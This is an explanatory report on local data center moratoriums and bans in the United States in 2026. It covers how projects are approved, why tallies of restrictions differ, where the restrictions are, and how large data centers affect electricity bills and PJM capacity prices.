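# Local Moratoriums and Bans on Data Centers in the United States, August 2026

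## What data centers are and who approves them

Data centers are buildings or campuses of computer servers, with their own power supply and cooling, that run AI and other online services. A local data center moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for new ones. At the start of August 2026, more than 500 local bans, some temporary and some permanent, were in force across the United States, according to The Information's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback* (2026). New York also paused its environmental permits for the largest new data centers on July 14, for up to a year. On August 3, the governor of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited every data center seeking a connection to the state's main grid. Both dates come from *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026), by Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt of the Congressional Research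 Service (CRS), which advises Congress.

### What a data center contains, and why AI made them larger

A data center holds servers, storage drives and the network equipment that links them. It also has cooling machinery and backup power, typically batteries and diesel generators. Computing equipment uses roughly half of the electricity, according to Lawson and colleagues, and cooling uses about 40%, because the machines give off heat whenever they run. Lighting, security systems and losses in the wiring account for the rest.

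Developers state the size of a site as the most electric power it can draw at one moment, in megawatts (MW). The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) equates 100 MW with the needs of about 80,000 US households. Running at 100 MW around the clock for a year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, and the average household uses 10,566. One megawatt therefore corresponds to about 800 homes, and one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, to about 800,000. These comparisons somewhat overstate actual use, since a site rarely runs at its limit all year. Servers that train large AI models average 70 to 80% of their rated maximum, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026).

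*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) puts most data centers built before the AI boom at 1 to 2 megawatts or less, and a site of some tens of megawatts used to count as large. Data centers now use more power partly because AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally designed to render video. The Congressional Research Service reports that an advanced GPU is rated at up to 700 watts, compared with 150 to 350 watts for the ordinary server processors of early 2025. A standard AI server contains eight GPUs and draws 10 to 20 times the power of a traditional server. Dozens of servers fill a rack, and a state-of-the-art rack consumes 120 kilowatts, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). By the household arithmetic above, one such rack uses as much electricity as about 100 homes.

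The other part is how training works. Training a large model is a single computation that engineers split across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually, often for months. Short, fast connections make this much easier, so a company that wants more computing power for training has a strong reason to add it to one campus. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) points out that larger sites also tend to use proportionally less electricity for cooling and other overheads. The same paper notes that engineers have proposed dividing training among several sites, since land and power supply limit how far one campus can grow.

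Data center campuses are still getting larger. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permit records, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2.3 GW of computing equipment in 2028. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. In July 2026, OpenAI announced Project Camellia, a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia that at full power would use as much electricity as about 2.6 million households. A 1 GW site may cost $35 billion to $60 billion to build.

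The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A local pause of six months or a year is long compared with that schedule. Power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build.

### From land purchase to building permit

A developer has proposed the Ranalli Lysander Data Center, a 300 MW campus on 120 acres near Syracuse, New York. A project like this needs land, zoning approval, a site plan, a grid connection, air and water permits and a building permit, roughly in that order, although developers usually pursue several at once. No single agency approves the whole project. Data centers fall mostly under state and local siting authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), and no federal permit applies to all of them. Federal agencies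 are involved only in particular circumstances, such as when a project uses federal land, a nuclear plant or a new interstate gas pipeline.

Buying the land needs no public approval. Developers look for sites near substations, high-voltage lines and fiber-optic cables, in places where the utility has spare power. As the established data center regions run short of power, developers are turning to rural areas. Much of the land there is zoned for agriculture, so the project must go before local officials.

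Zoning law divides a town or county into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Where a data center is a by-right use, officials must approve it without a discretionary vote if it meets the written standards. Many places allowed data centers by right without planning to. Researchers at UC Davis found that most states, counties and cities had no language on data centers in their ordinances before the boom. Officials approved them as ordinary industrial or commercial buildings. According to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026), Aurora, Illinois, classed them as warehouses for years, so city staff approved new ones with no public hearing.

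A conditional use, which some codes call a special use, needs a case-by-case permit, usually after a public hearing, and the deciding board can attach conditions or refuse. Many counties, including Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia, have changed data centers from a by-right use to a conditional one, according to *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges 2026), a review of more than 700 policies. Applicants there may have to supply site assessments and noise studies. If the district does not allow data centers at all, the developer has to ask for a rezoning, which changes the zoning map. In Lyon County, Nevada, the planning commission voted unanimously in the summer of 2025 to rezone more than 500 acres of farmland at a developer's request.

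In a typical locality, the planning commission holds the hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected council or county board takes the final vote on a rezoning. A refusal stops the project on that site unless the developer returns with a different proposal or wins in court. Neither a power contract nor a state air permit gives the developer a right to build on land with the wrong zoning. A few hundred residents at a town meeting can therefore strongly influence a project worth billions of dollars. Some states have taken away local governments' power to refuse. For example, a recent West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

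The next step is the site plan, a detailed drawing of buildings, roads, drainage, generators and screening. Planning staff or the planning commission usually decide on it. AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from a contractors' association, lists backup generators, water use, building scale, setbacks (the required distance from the property line) and visual impact among the things local governments review. Officials at this stage check the plan against standards, so a rejection normally leads to new drawings and a delay of some months.

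Power companies control interconnection, the process through which a large customer joins the grid. The local utility usually studies smaller data centers. A site of several hundred megawatts typically connects straight to the high-voltage transmission system, so the transmission provider, which may or may not be the same company, does the study. Engineers check whether the grid can carry the new load in the few hours of highest demand, on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If they find a risk, the customer must wait until new lines or power plants are ready. A poor result delays a project rather than forbidding it, though a wait of several years can end it. In some states an energy commission also helps decide where large consumers may connect. No standard federal procedure exists, but in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the regional grid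 operators under its jurisdiction to show that their rules deal adequately with large loads or to propose new ones.

Developers who do not want to wait can build on-site power plants, usually gas-fired. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which 25% of planned data center capacity would rely on such plants. Only about 2 GW of this on-site generation was running in mid-2026.

Generators need air permits, most of which state or local environmental agencies issue under the federal Clean Air Act. Developers must get the permit before they start building the generators. For a site on grid power, the permit mostly covers backup diesel engines, which get a lighter review because they rarely run. Many existing data centers never needed a permit. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its environmental agency listed 184 construction air permits for them. A gas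 plant of hundreds of megawatts can require both a stricter review before construction and a separate operating permit. Refusing a permit for the generators in practice blocks the whole site, because hardly any operator would open a large data center without backup power. Stan (2026) reports in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* that New York's governor used the air permit stage to impose the state's pause on data centers of 50 MW or more.

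Municipal systems supply about 97% of the water that US data centers use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), so getting water usually starts with a contract. For a large customer, the city and the operator may set the terms in a service agreement. An operator who wants to pump from a river or an aquifer may need a state or local permit, which tends to take longer. Most data centers send their wastewater to the public treatment plant. Those that discharge into a stream need a Clean Water Act permit, generally from the state. Filling wetlands during construction requires another permit under the act, which the US Army Corps of Engineers issues in most states. If a city declines to supply water or a state denies a withdrawal, the developer has to find another source or a cooling system that uses less water.

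The building permit comes last. The local building department checks the plans against construction codes, and its officials have little room to refuse a project that complies. A moratorium can still block the permit. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that Edmond, Oklahoma, accepts neither rezoning nor building-permit applications for data centers during its moratorium. The city council extended the moratorium in November 2026 until June 30, 2027.

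### Moratoriums, bans and the growth of the wave

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most local moratoriums were pauses for drafting development standards. *The Rack Report* (2026), from the law firm Perkins Coie, calls such measures regulatory "time-outs". Whether a moratorium applies to a project already under way depends largely on vested rights, which legally protect a developer from rules adopted after the project has reached a certain stage.

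A ban forbids data centers in all or part of a jurisdiction and has no end date. Warrenton, Virginia, and Big Rapids Township, Michigan, removed data centers from their permitted uses, which had the same effect as a ban in the areas concerned. A moratorium can also lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, first passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. News reports often use "ban" for moratoriums too, and some trackers also count other restrictions, such as restrictive zoning rules.

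Local bans and moratoriums on data centers were isolated cases in 2023 and remained uncommon through 2025. Peculiar, Missouri, and Groton were early examples. Prince George's County, Maryland, a large suburban county next to Washington, adopted a six-month pause in September 2025. These measures became much more common in 2026. On May 7, with the 300 MW proposal pending, the Lysander town board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium at a meeting attended by more than 350 residents, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that by late June The Information had found more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. In July alone, more than 150 towns and counties followed, many of them in emergency meetings. Hillsboro, a technology hub outside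 Portland, became the first city in Oregon to approve a pause, on July 27. By the first week of August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to stop new construction.

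## How many localities have restricted data centers

Published counts of local data center restrictions for August 2026 range from 76 local governments to nearly 700 measures. The counts differ mostly because of what each tracker includes and how many local records its staff search. The four broadest counts of measures that had passed range from just under 500 to about 590. Roughly 500 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many towns, cities and counties had adopted a ban or moratorium by early fall.

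### The main tallies

The best-known figure, more than 500 active bans at the start of August, comes from The Information, a technology news outlet whose staff analyzed thousands of legal documents and local news reports. Its late-June list had more than 300 bans, and it counted more than 150 from July, which together fall somewhat short of 500. Rounding may explain part of the difference, and older ordinances found later may explain the rest. Any tracker's total rises when its staff find an old measure as well as when a council passes a new one, so comparing two editions of the same list can overstate how fast bans are spreading.

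Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate, counted "restrictive local laws", a broader category than bans. Stan reports that Heatmap's August total was more than 530 laws in 42 states, nearly 190 of them dating from June 1 or later. About 340 were therefore older. This is more than The Information had found by late June, as one would expect from a broader definition.

The highest figure comes from the FracTracker Alliance, which maps oil, gas and data center development. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, analyzed the group's spreadsheet for The Daily Yonder, a rural news outlet. The article refers to nearly 700 "bans" as of August, but the spreadsheet also includes zoning updates and other protective ordinances, and some entries are only proposals. Local governments had enacted 84% of the measures, or about 590.

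GatherGov, a company that sells alerts about local government meetings to developers, searches the agendas and minutes of more than 9,000 cities and counties. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) reported on September 10 that moratoriums had come up in 1,030 jurisdictions since January. An AI model, Claude Sonnet, sorted the discussions by stage. The headline figure is 632 jurisdictions that "hit pause", but fewer than half of them had a moratorium, with 270 having adopted one and 25 having extended one. Another 120 had introduced an ordinance or held a first reading, and 232 had ordered a staff study or legal review. These four groups add up to 647, so some jurisdictions were probably counted at two stages. Adhikari writes that a staff study leads to adoption more often than not, which would make 632 a rough forecast of how many jurisdictions will adopt a moratorium.

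Scripps News reported on October 7 that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban (ABC 10 News, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026).

Several other counts are much lower. The National League of Cities, an association of municipal governments, released a tracker in August listing 76 localities that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* notes that the list is far from exhaustive and cites a Georgia Tech center that found almost 40 local governments with an approved moratorium in Georgia alone. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, from the same summer, gives only a minimum of "at least 100 localities".

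Interconnected Capital's *US Data Center Moratorium Tracker* (2026), one of two trackers already running in the spring, covers bans and moratoriums by cities, counties and states. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* drew on it for a headline about 69 jurisdictions that "block new builds", but the article itself gives 50 active bans and four permanent ones. The tracker's other entries were proposals, bans under discussion and expired bans. It had 78 entries in all, up from eight in May 2025.

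The other spring list is Bommarito's public dataset, *Moratorium Nation* (2026). AI research agents collected about 4,400 ordinances, board minutes and news articles from all 50 states. In April the dataset listed 222 moratoriums, of which 148 were in force, 24 were pending and 50 had ended or been replaced by other rules. But it also includes moratoriums on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, so the total is too high for data centers alone.

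| Tally | Date (2026) | Figure | Includes proposals | Includes zoning limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 222 measures, 148 in force | Yes | No |
| Interconnected Capital | Spring | 78 entries, 54 in force | Yes | No |
| The Information | Start of August | More than 500 | No | No |
| Heatmap, as reported by Stan | August | More than 530 laws | No | Probably |
| National League of Cities, as reported by Route Fifty | August | 76 localities | Yes | In a separate list of 28 ordinances |
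| FracTracker, as reported by Tilton | August | Nearly 700 measures, about 590 enacted | Yes | Yes |
| Adhikari | September 10 | 632 localities, 295 with a moratorium | Yes | No |
| Scripps, as reported by ABC 10 News | October 7 | Nearly 500 localities | No | No |

### How one county can appear on some lists and not others

In a hypothetical example, the board of Alder County adopts a six-month moratorium on data centers on January 20, 2026. The moratorium expires on July 20, and that evening the board passes a zoning ordinance that makes data centers a conditional use and requires them to be at least 1,000 feet from the nearest property line.

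Alder County has no ban in force on August 1, so The Information would not count it among active bans. Adhikari would still count it among the 270 adopters, because the board adopted a moratorium in 2026. Interconnected Capital would keep the moratorium on its list, marked as expired. FracTracker would include the July zoning ordinance, and Heatmap probably would too, even though developers can apply to build in the county again. The National League of Cities would record the ordinance on its separate list of zoning and development rules.

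Counts also differ depending on whether they tally measures or places. Adhikari reports that Rio Grande County, Colorado, passed a one-year moratorium and a separate ban on hyperscale facilities in a single action, which counts as two measures but one jurisdiction.

Trackers also have to decide when to count a measure as passed. *Data Centers*, a weekly briefing on local rules (Urbano, 2026), lists Alachua, Florida, among the moratoriums approved in mid-September, based on a vote by the local Planning and Zoning Commission. A stricter tracker might count it only after the elected commissioners approve it.

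The same problem affects the count of states. In early September, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) counted two statewide blocks on permits, in New York and Texas. Six days later, Adhikari called New York the only state with a statewide moratorium. Either count is defensible because the Texas block comes from a governor's order, not a moratorium law. Heatmap found moratorium bills in at least 15 states but expected few, if any, to become law soon.

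### Pauses, permanent bans and typical lengths

Most of the measures are temporary. None of the four broadest counts has a published breakdown of pauses and permanent bans, but the smaller lists include few permanent bans. Interconnected Capital listed four among 54 measures in force in the spring, and the National League of Cities listed three among 76 attempts, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri.

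The League's list of three permanent bans is incomplete. It omits San Marcos, Texas, where the city council voted 4 to 3 in June to make data centers ineligible in every zoning district. More places have since adopted permanent bans, including Woodford County, Kentucky, in September. Even so, permanent bans probably make up less than a tenth of the total.

Moratoriums usually last six to 18 months, and the most common initial term is 12 months, according to Adhikari. In April, Bommarito gave a range of six to 12 months. The shortest are emergency measures, such as the 45-day pause in Commerce, California. Longer ones include the three-year moratorium that Huron County, Michigan, approved in May, according to News From The States.

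The week of September 14 to 18 shows the usual mix. Urbano lists nine new moratoriums and gives the length of eight. Four last a year, those in Statesville, North Carolina, and Foley, Alabama, last about six months, the one in Woodburn, Oregon, lasts 120 days, and the one in Lima, Ohio, lasts 18 months. That same week, the town board of Massena, New York, voted down a moratorium, clearing the way for a 400 MW project. Such refusals are uncommon in the records. Adhikari found nine in the first eight months of 2026, including Little Rock, Tallahassee and Cheyenne, Wyoming.

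Some of the places on these lists had no proposed data center to stop. Officials in Alachua, Woodburn and Foley all said that no project was pending when they approved their moratoriums. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, described this as a trend, with state and local governments from Alaska to Florida acting before any developer has come forward. This is one reason to be careful with the totals, which count a pause in a town that no developer has approached the same as one that stops a gigawatt campus. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at only 2.3 GW.

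Adhikari argues that places with a pending application tend to ban data centers permanently, while those acting before one arrives tend to pause them. Monterey Park fits this pattern because its ban grew out of a fight over one proposed conversion. San Marcos fits less well because no developer had proposed a data center inside the city limits, though at least two had proposed sites just outside them.

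### Where the restrictions are

By late June the restrictions were concentrated in the Midwest and the South, according to Chang. In September, according to Adhikari, 45 jurisdictions in Georgia had adopted a moratorium or were formally considering one, more than in any other state. North Carolina had 39, Florida 37, Wisconsin 36 and New Jersey 33, while Michigan, California and Massachusetts each had at least 20. Adhikari's figures include studies and draft ordinances, so the number of moratoriums in force is lower, in some states perhaps much lower. Georgia's figure is the easiest to check, and Georgia Tech's count of almost 40 approved moratoriums is close to it.

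Local efforts to restrict data centers in California increased during the fall. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums and bans that local governments had passed or proposed since June.

Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers* found that most bans were in states that already had data centers. Restrictions have also spread to new states. Bommarito's April list included moratoriums in 30 states, with 13 of those states accounting for more than four-fifths of the total. Heatmap's August list covered 42 states. The comparison is only approximate because the lists use different definitions, but Bommarito's covered fewer states even though it also included pauses on solar, wind and battery projects.

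Some local governments copy their neighbors' moratoriums. In 88 of the 1,030 jurisdictions that GatherGov follows, fewer than a tenth, the meeting record directly refers to another place's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. El Monte, California, for example, used neighboring Montebello's 45-day ordinance as a template. In Florida, where almost no local government had discussed a moratorium before, 37 jurisdictions entered a formal process within months, many of them in adjacent counties. Adhikari calls this contagion and advises developers to treat any county that borders a moratorium as a higher risk. An existing ordinance saves the next county the work of drafting one, but neighbors may also be reacting to the same project or utility.

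Rural areas account for only a quarter of the measures in FracTracker's data, although developers plan two-thirds of new data centers there. Tilton counted 151 enacted measures in rural areas, across 34 states. One likely explanation for the low share is that metropolitan areas have hosted data centers for decades, while many rural counties are only now receiving their first proposals. Rural residents also find it harder to organize where no local newspaper reports on a project. The lack of newspapers may also lower the rural count, because a tracker that relies on local news will miss some actions by remote county boards.

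The Daily Yonder follows a federal classification that labels whole counties as rural or metropolitan, so a farming town in the same county as a city counts as metropolitan. Lysander, New York, where a developer wants to build on 120 acres, counts as urban because it is in the Syracuse metropolitan area. The rural share would probably be higher if researchers classified each town separately.

### Changes since August

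The Scripps figure from October 7 appears to be the most recent national count. Its total of "nearly 500" is lower than the August totals from The Information, Heatmap and FracTracker, but this probably does not reflect a decline, because local governments were still adopting several moratoriums a week in September and few had ended theirs. Lists compiled by different teams could easily differ by a few dozen.

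Adhikari reported in early September that 25 jurisdictions had extended a moratorium, five had repealed one and three had let one expire. This is the nearest evidence available, because no public tally follows the August moratoriums through to December. In Georgia, Social Circle let its moratorium lapse after passing data center regulations, and DeKalb County extended its moratorium through March 2027. Most of the year's moratoriums had not yet reached their end date, so the ratio of about three extensions to each ending may well change. Of the 222 older measures in Bommarito's April dataset, which go back to 2018, 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded.

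Judging by their typical lengths, most of the restrictions reported in the August headlines are probably still in force. Six-month moratoriums adopted before June and 120-day pauses adopted in July would have expired by early December unless officials renewed them. But 12-month pauses are more common, and those adopted in July last until the summer of 2027. The six-month pauses among July's 150 or more new bans come up for renewal in January 2027.

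## Electricity bills and grid capacity

A new data center can raise or lower nearby households' electricity bills. A large customer helps pay for existing equipment when a region has spare power plants and lines, and most studies of US rates through 2024 found that growing demand slightly lowered prices. But a large customer can raise prices for everyone when power is short. This has happened since 2025 in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the large data center cluster in northern Virginia.

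### How a data center changes a household's bill

A household's electricity bill pays for power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and the local distribution network, along with taxes and fees. Large data centers mostly affect the first two costs, because they hardly use the local network.

The cost of power plants has two parts. Energy charges cover fuel and the other costs of producing each megawatt-hour (MWh). Capacity charges pay plant owners for promising to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity in an auction, normally three years ahead. Its staff forecast the peak, add a reserve and accept offers from the cheapest upward until they have enough. Every accepted plant receives the price set by the most expensive accepted offer. A data center that adds 1% to demand can therefore raise the price of all capacity bought in the auction. Utilities pass the increase on to customers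 across the region, including those in counties without data centers. A town's moratorium does not lower this price if developers build elsewhere in PJM.

Many utilities outside PJM own their plants and have no capacity auction. If such a utility needs a new plant for a data center, it asks the state regulator for permission to build one and recovers the cost, plus a return for its investors, over several decades.

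Transmission costs reach households in two stages. The regional grid operator first divides the cost of major lines among utilities, using formulas that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. State regulators then decide how much each utility may collect and divide it among customer classes, usually residential, commercial and industrial. They typically allocate the cost of plants, lines and substations according to each class's share of peak demand, the cost of fuel according to how much energy each class uses, and the cost of meters and billing according to how many customers it has. If state regulators assign data centers less than it costs to serve them, the other classes pay the difference.

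### A worked example

A 500 MW data center running at 80% of its maximum draws an average of 400 MW. Over a year, it uses about 3.5 million MWh, as much as about 332,000 average households.

The developers' best argument on bills is that a large customer spreads the utility's fixed costs over more sales. Suppose the local utility has a peak demand of 4,000 MW and fixed costs of $1 billion a year. Its 800,000 households account for half the peak, so they pay $500 million of the fixed costs, or $625 each. The data center raises the peak to 4,500 MW, which reduces the households' share from one half to four ninths. If the utility needs no new equipment, each household now pays about $556, or $69 less a year.

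In this example, the saving disappears when the new plants and lines cost the utility $125 million a year. If they cost $300 million a year and the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, each household pays about $97 more than before the data center came.

Now suppose the site needs a new substation that costs $75 million to build, or about $9 million a year including maintenance, taxes and the investors' return. Under direct assignment, the data center pays the whole $9 million. Under a rule that divides the cost by share of peak demand, the data center pays $1 million, households pay $4 million and other businesses pay $4 million. That adds $5 a year to each household's bill. The substation therefore matters much less to household bills than whether the region needs new power plants.

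### Capacity prices and reliability in PJM

PJM's capacity price rose more than tenfold in three auctions, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin in the table is the capacity above expected peak demand.

| Delivery year, from June | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Reserve margin secured | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
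| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

A household that accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of peak demand would have cost its supplier about $26 in capacity charges in 2024/25 and about $300 in 2026/27. Bills rose by less in many places because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they do not buy all their capacity at the auction price.

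The latest auction, held in July 2026, covers the year starting in June 2028, so it has not yet affected bills. The price hit a cap that PJM had agreed on with the region's governors and FERC. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At that price, the same amount of capacity would have cost about $28 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

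Even at the capped price, the auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, which aims for no more than one shortage of power in ten years. The previous auction fell short by about 6,500 MW. PJM (2026) expects to operate with slimmer reserves and more risk, though the gap does not mean that blackouts will follow. New plants and upgrades added only 525 MW in the July auction, while the demand forecast grew by almost 1,400 MW, largely because of data centers and other large customers. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, cites PJM's own conclusion that its capacity market cannot secure enough supply, partly because the market guarantees a price for only one year.

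The best-known estimate of how much data centers add to capacity costs comes from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. The firm recalculates each auction without data centers in the demand forecast and compares the result with the actual cost. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive, a trade news outlet, that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the July auction. Over the last four auctions, they were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46%.

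These sums measure how much more the auctions cost. Households will pay less than that, because data centers that open will pay part of the increase themselves. Much of the increase, however, comes from data centers that may never open. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs from the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion to sites not yet built. If those projects fail, other customers will have paid for capacity they did not need. The headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) overstates the cost of unbuilt data centers as $47 billion over three years, which was the cost of all the capacity PJM bought. The monitor attributed $21.3 billion to forecast data centers.

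Data centers added $10.48 per MWh to PJM's wholesale power cost through capacity charges in the first seven months of 2026, according to the monitor's figures reported by Utility Dive (2026). A household with average consumption would pay about $111 a year for this if its supplier passed on the full amount. Total wholesale costs rose by about $37 per MWh from a year earlier over the same period, so capacity charges for data centers account for less than a third of the increase. Data centers probably caused some of the rest by raising energy and transmission costs, which the $10.48 leaves out.

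Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM itself. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, and spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The timing gives their argument some support, because the price first jumped in the auction where PJM changed how it credits plants for reliability. But the argument does not refute the monitor, who calculates what data centers cost under PJM's existing rules, even though better rules might have made the same demand cheaper to serve.

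Transmission costs are a separate dispute. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's utility customers before regulators, filed a complaint with FERC in May 2026 over $22 billion of PJM transmission projects that he attributes overwhelmingly to data centers. Lapp (2026) calculates that Maryland customers are responsible for $2 billion of this total and will pay $1.6 billion over the next ten years, although the state has few data centers to share the cost.

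Demand forecasts have also started to fall. In the summer, PJM planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW or so to close the gap left by the July auction. By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The drop is good for reliability, but it also suggests that the monitor was right to worry about speculative projects, since the July auction had already set its price using the higher forecast.

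### Studies of retail rates

Outside PJM, the evidence mostly favors the developers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew more from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. This correlation could be misleading, because data centers may choose places where power is cheap. *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), a study from EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, uses an econometric method to correct for the choice of location and still finds that data centers modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024.

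By contrast, a Georgia Tech working paper from March 2026 found that electricity rates rose slightly on average in some of the counties studied after they received their first data center, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3. The researchers used other counties as a control group, but utility territories often cover many counties, which makes a local effect hard to isolate.

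In Virginia, which has a very large number of data centers, the state legislature's audit commission found that current rates "appropriately allocate costs" to the customers who cause them, including data centers, according to AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*. AEI, a free-market think tank, cites this finding to argue that data centers have not been shifting their costs to households. It concedes that the Virginia and Berkeley studies are both backward-looking.

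The Berkeley and EPRI results stop in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices reached bills in June 2025. E3 notes that PJM was already an exception to the Berkeley finding. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also finds that demand growth is associated with lower prices nationally, but that proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM and contributed to shortages of grid equipment. According to Ryan Wiser, who led the Berkeley research, the effect of future growth on prices "could go either way" (*Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, 2025).

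Residential electricity rates rose 33% nationally between 2019 and 2025, compared with 27% for industrial customers, according to the Berkeley laboratory's latest update (Utility Dive, 2026). After inflation, the average rate for all customers was only about 3% higher than in 2019. But household rates rose faster in 2025, at more than twice the rate of inflation, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University review that Google's charitable arm helped fund. The review attributes the rise to several causes that vary by region, including grid repairs, storm and wildfire costs, natural gas prices and demand. Data centers are therefore more likely to be a cause of higher bills in New Jersey or Maryland than in most of the country.

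### Tariffs, minimum payments and deposits

State regulators' main tool is a separate tariff, a set of rates and contract terms that applies only to very large customers. Putting data centers in their own class lets regulators measure the cost of serving them and assign them the cost of substations and lines directly. In the worked example, this reduces each household's cost from $5 a year to nothing. A separate tariff cannot protect households from a higher regional capacity price, because that price applies to every class.

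A separate tariff also does not help if the data center uses much less power than its developer requested. Minimum payments address this. If the 500 MW site draws only 200 MW after the utility has built for 500, a contract with an 80% minimum still requires the operator to pay demand charges for 400 MW. The utility must recover the cost of the remaining 100 MW from other customers or find a new buyer for it.

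A company that owes minimum payments may become unable to make them, so many utilities also want a deposit, a bank guarantee or an exit fee. These discourage developers from requesting power for the same project in several places, and they provide some money if an operator goes bankrupt. They seldom cover the full life of the equipment. If the utility spreads the $75 million cost of the substation evenly over 30 years and the data center closes after ten, $50 million is still unpaid. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), Lapp's agency, warned PJM that existing customers might have to pay such costs if the AI companies suffer major losses.

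Legislatures have begun to write these protections into law. South Dakota's S.B. 135, passed in March 2026, requires data center operators to pay all the costs of supplying them and forbids utilities from including those costs in residential rates (Thompson and Richesin, *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*, 2026). The law also protects local governments' power to regulate data centers. Pennsylvania's H.B. 1834, which had passed the state House by the spring, would create a separate rate class for data centers of 25 MW or more. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) lists ratepayer-protection laws in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey, and reports that Pennsylvania now requires developers to fund their own energy infrastructure. A federal Ratepayer Protection Act had advanced out of committee by August.

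The effect of a law that makes data centers pay "all costs" depends on how regulators define a cost. They can easily assign the cost of a substation with one customer, but it is much harder to assign the cost of a transmission line that serves a data center and also relieves congestion for a nearby city. State law also does not control how PJM divides the cost of lines between states.

### Requiring data centers to bring their own power

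Ending the capacity shortage requires more supply or less demand. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own new generation. For those that cannot, PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts, so that their demand no longer affects the price for other customers. He argues that this is the only way for the hyperscalers to keep the promise they made at the White House in March to protect consumers from higher prices.

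The proposal would fix the largest problem in the PJM evidence, since households would no longer pay for forecasts of data centers that never open. It would not speed up power plant construction or settle who pays for transmission. Some bills go further, such as South Carolina's H. 4583, which would require new data centers to be entirely energy independent. A site that never joins the grid cannot raise its neighbors' capacity price, but it also contributes nothing to the utility's fixed costs, so households lose the $69 saving in the worked example. Neighbors also object to on-site gas plants.

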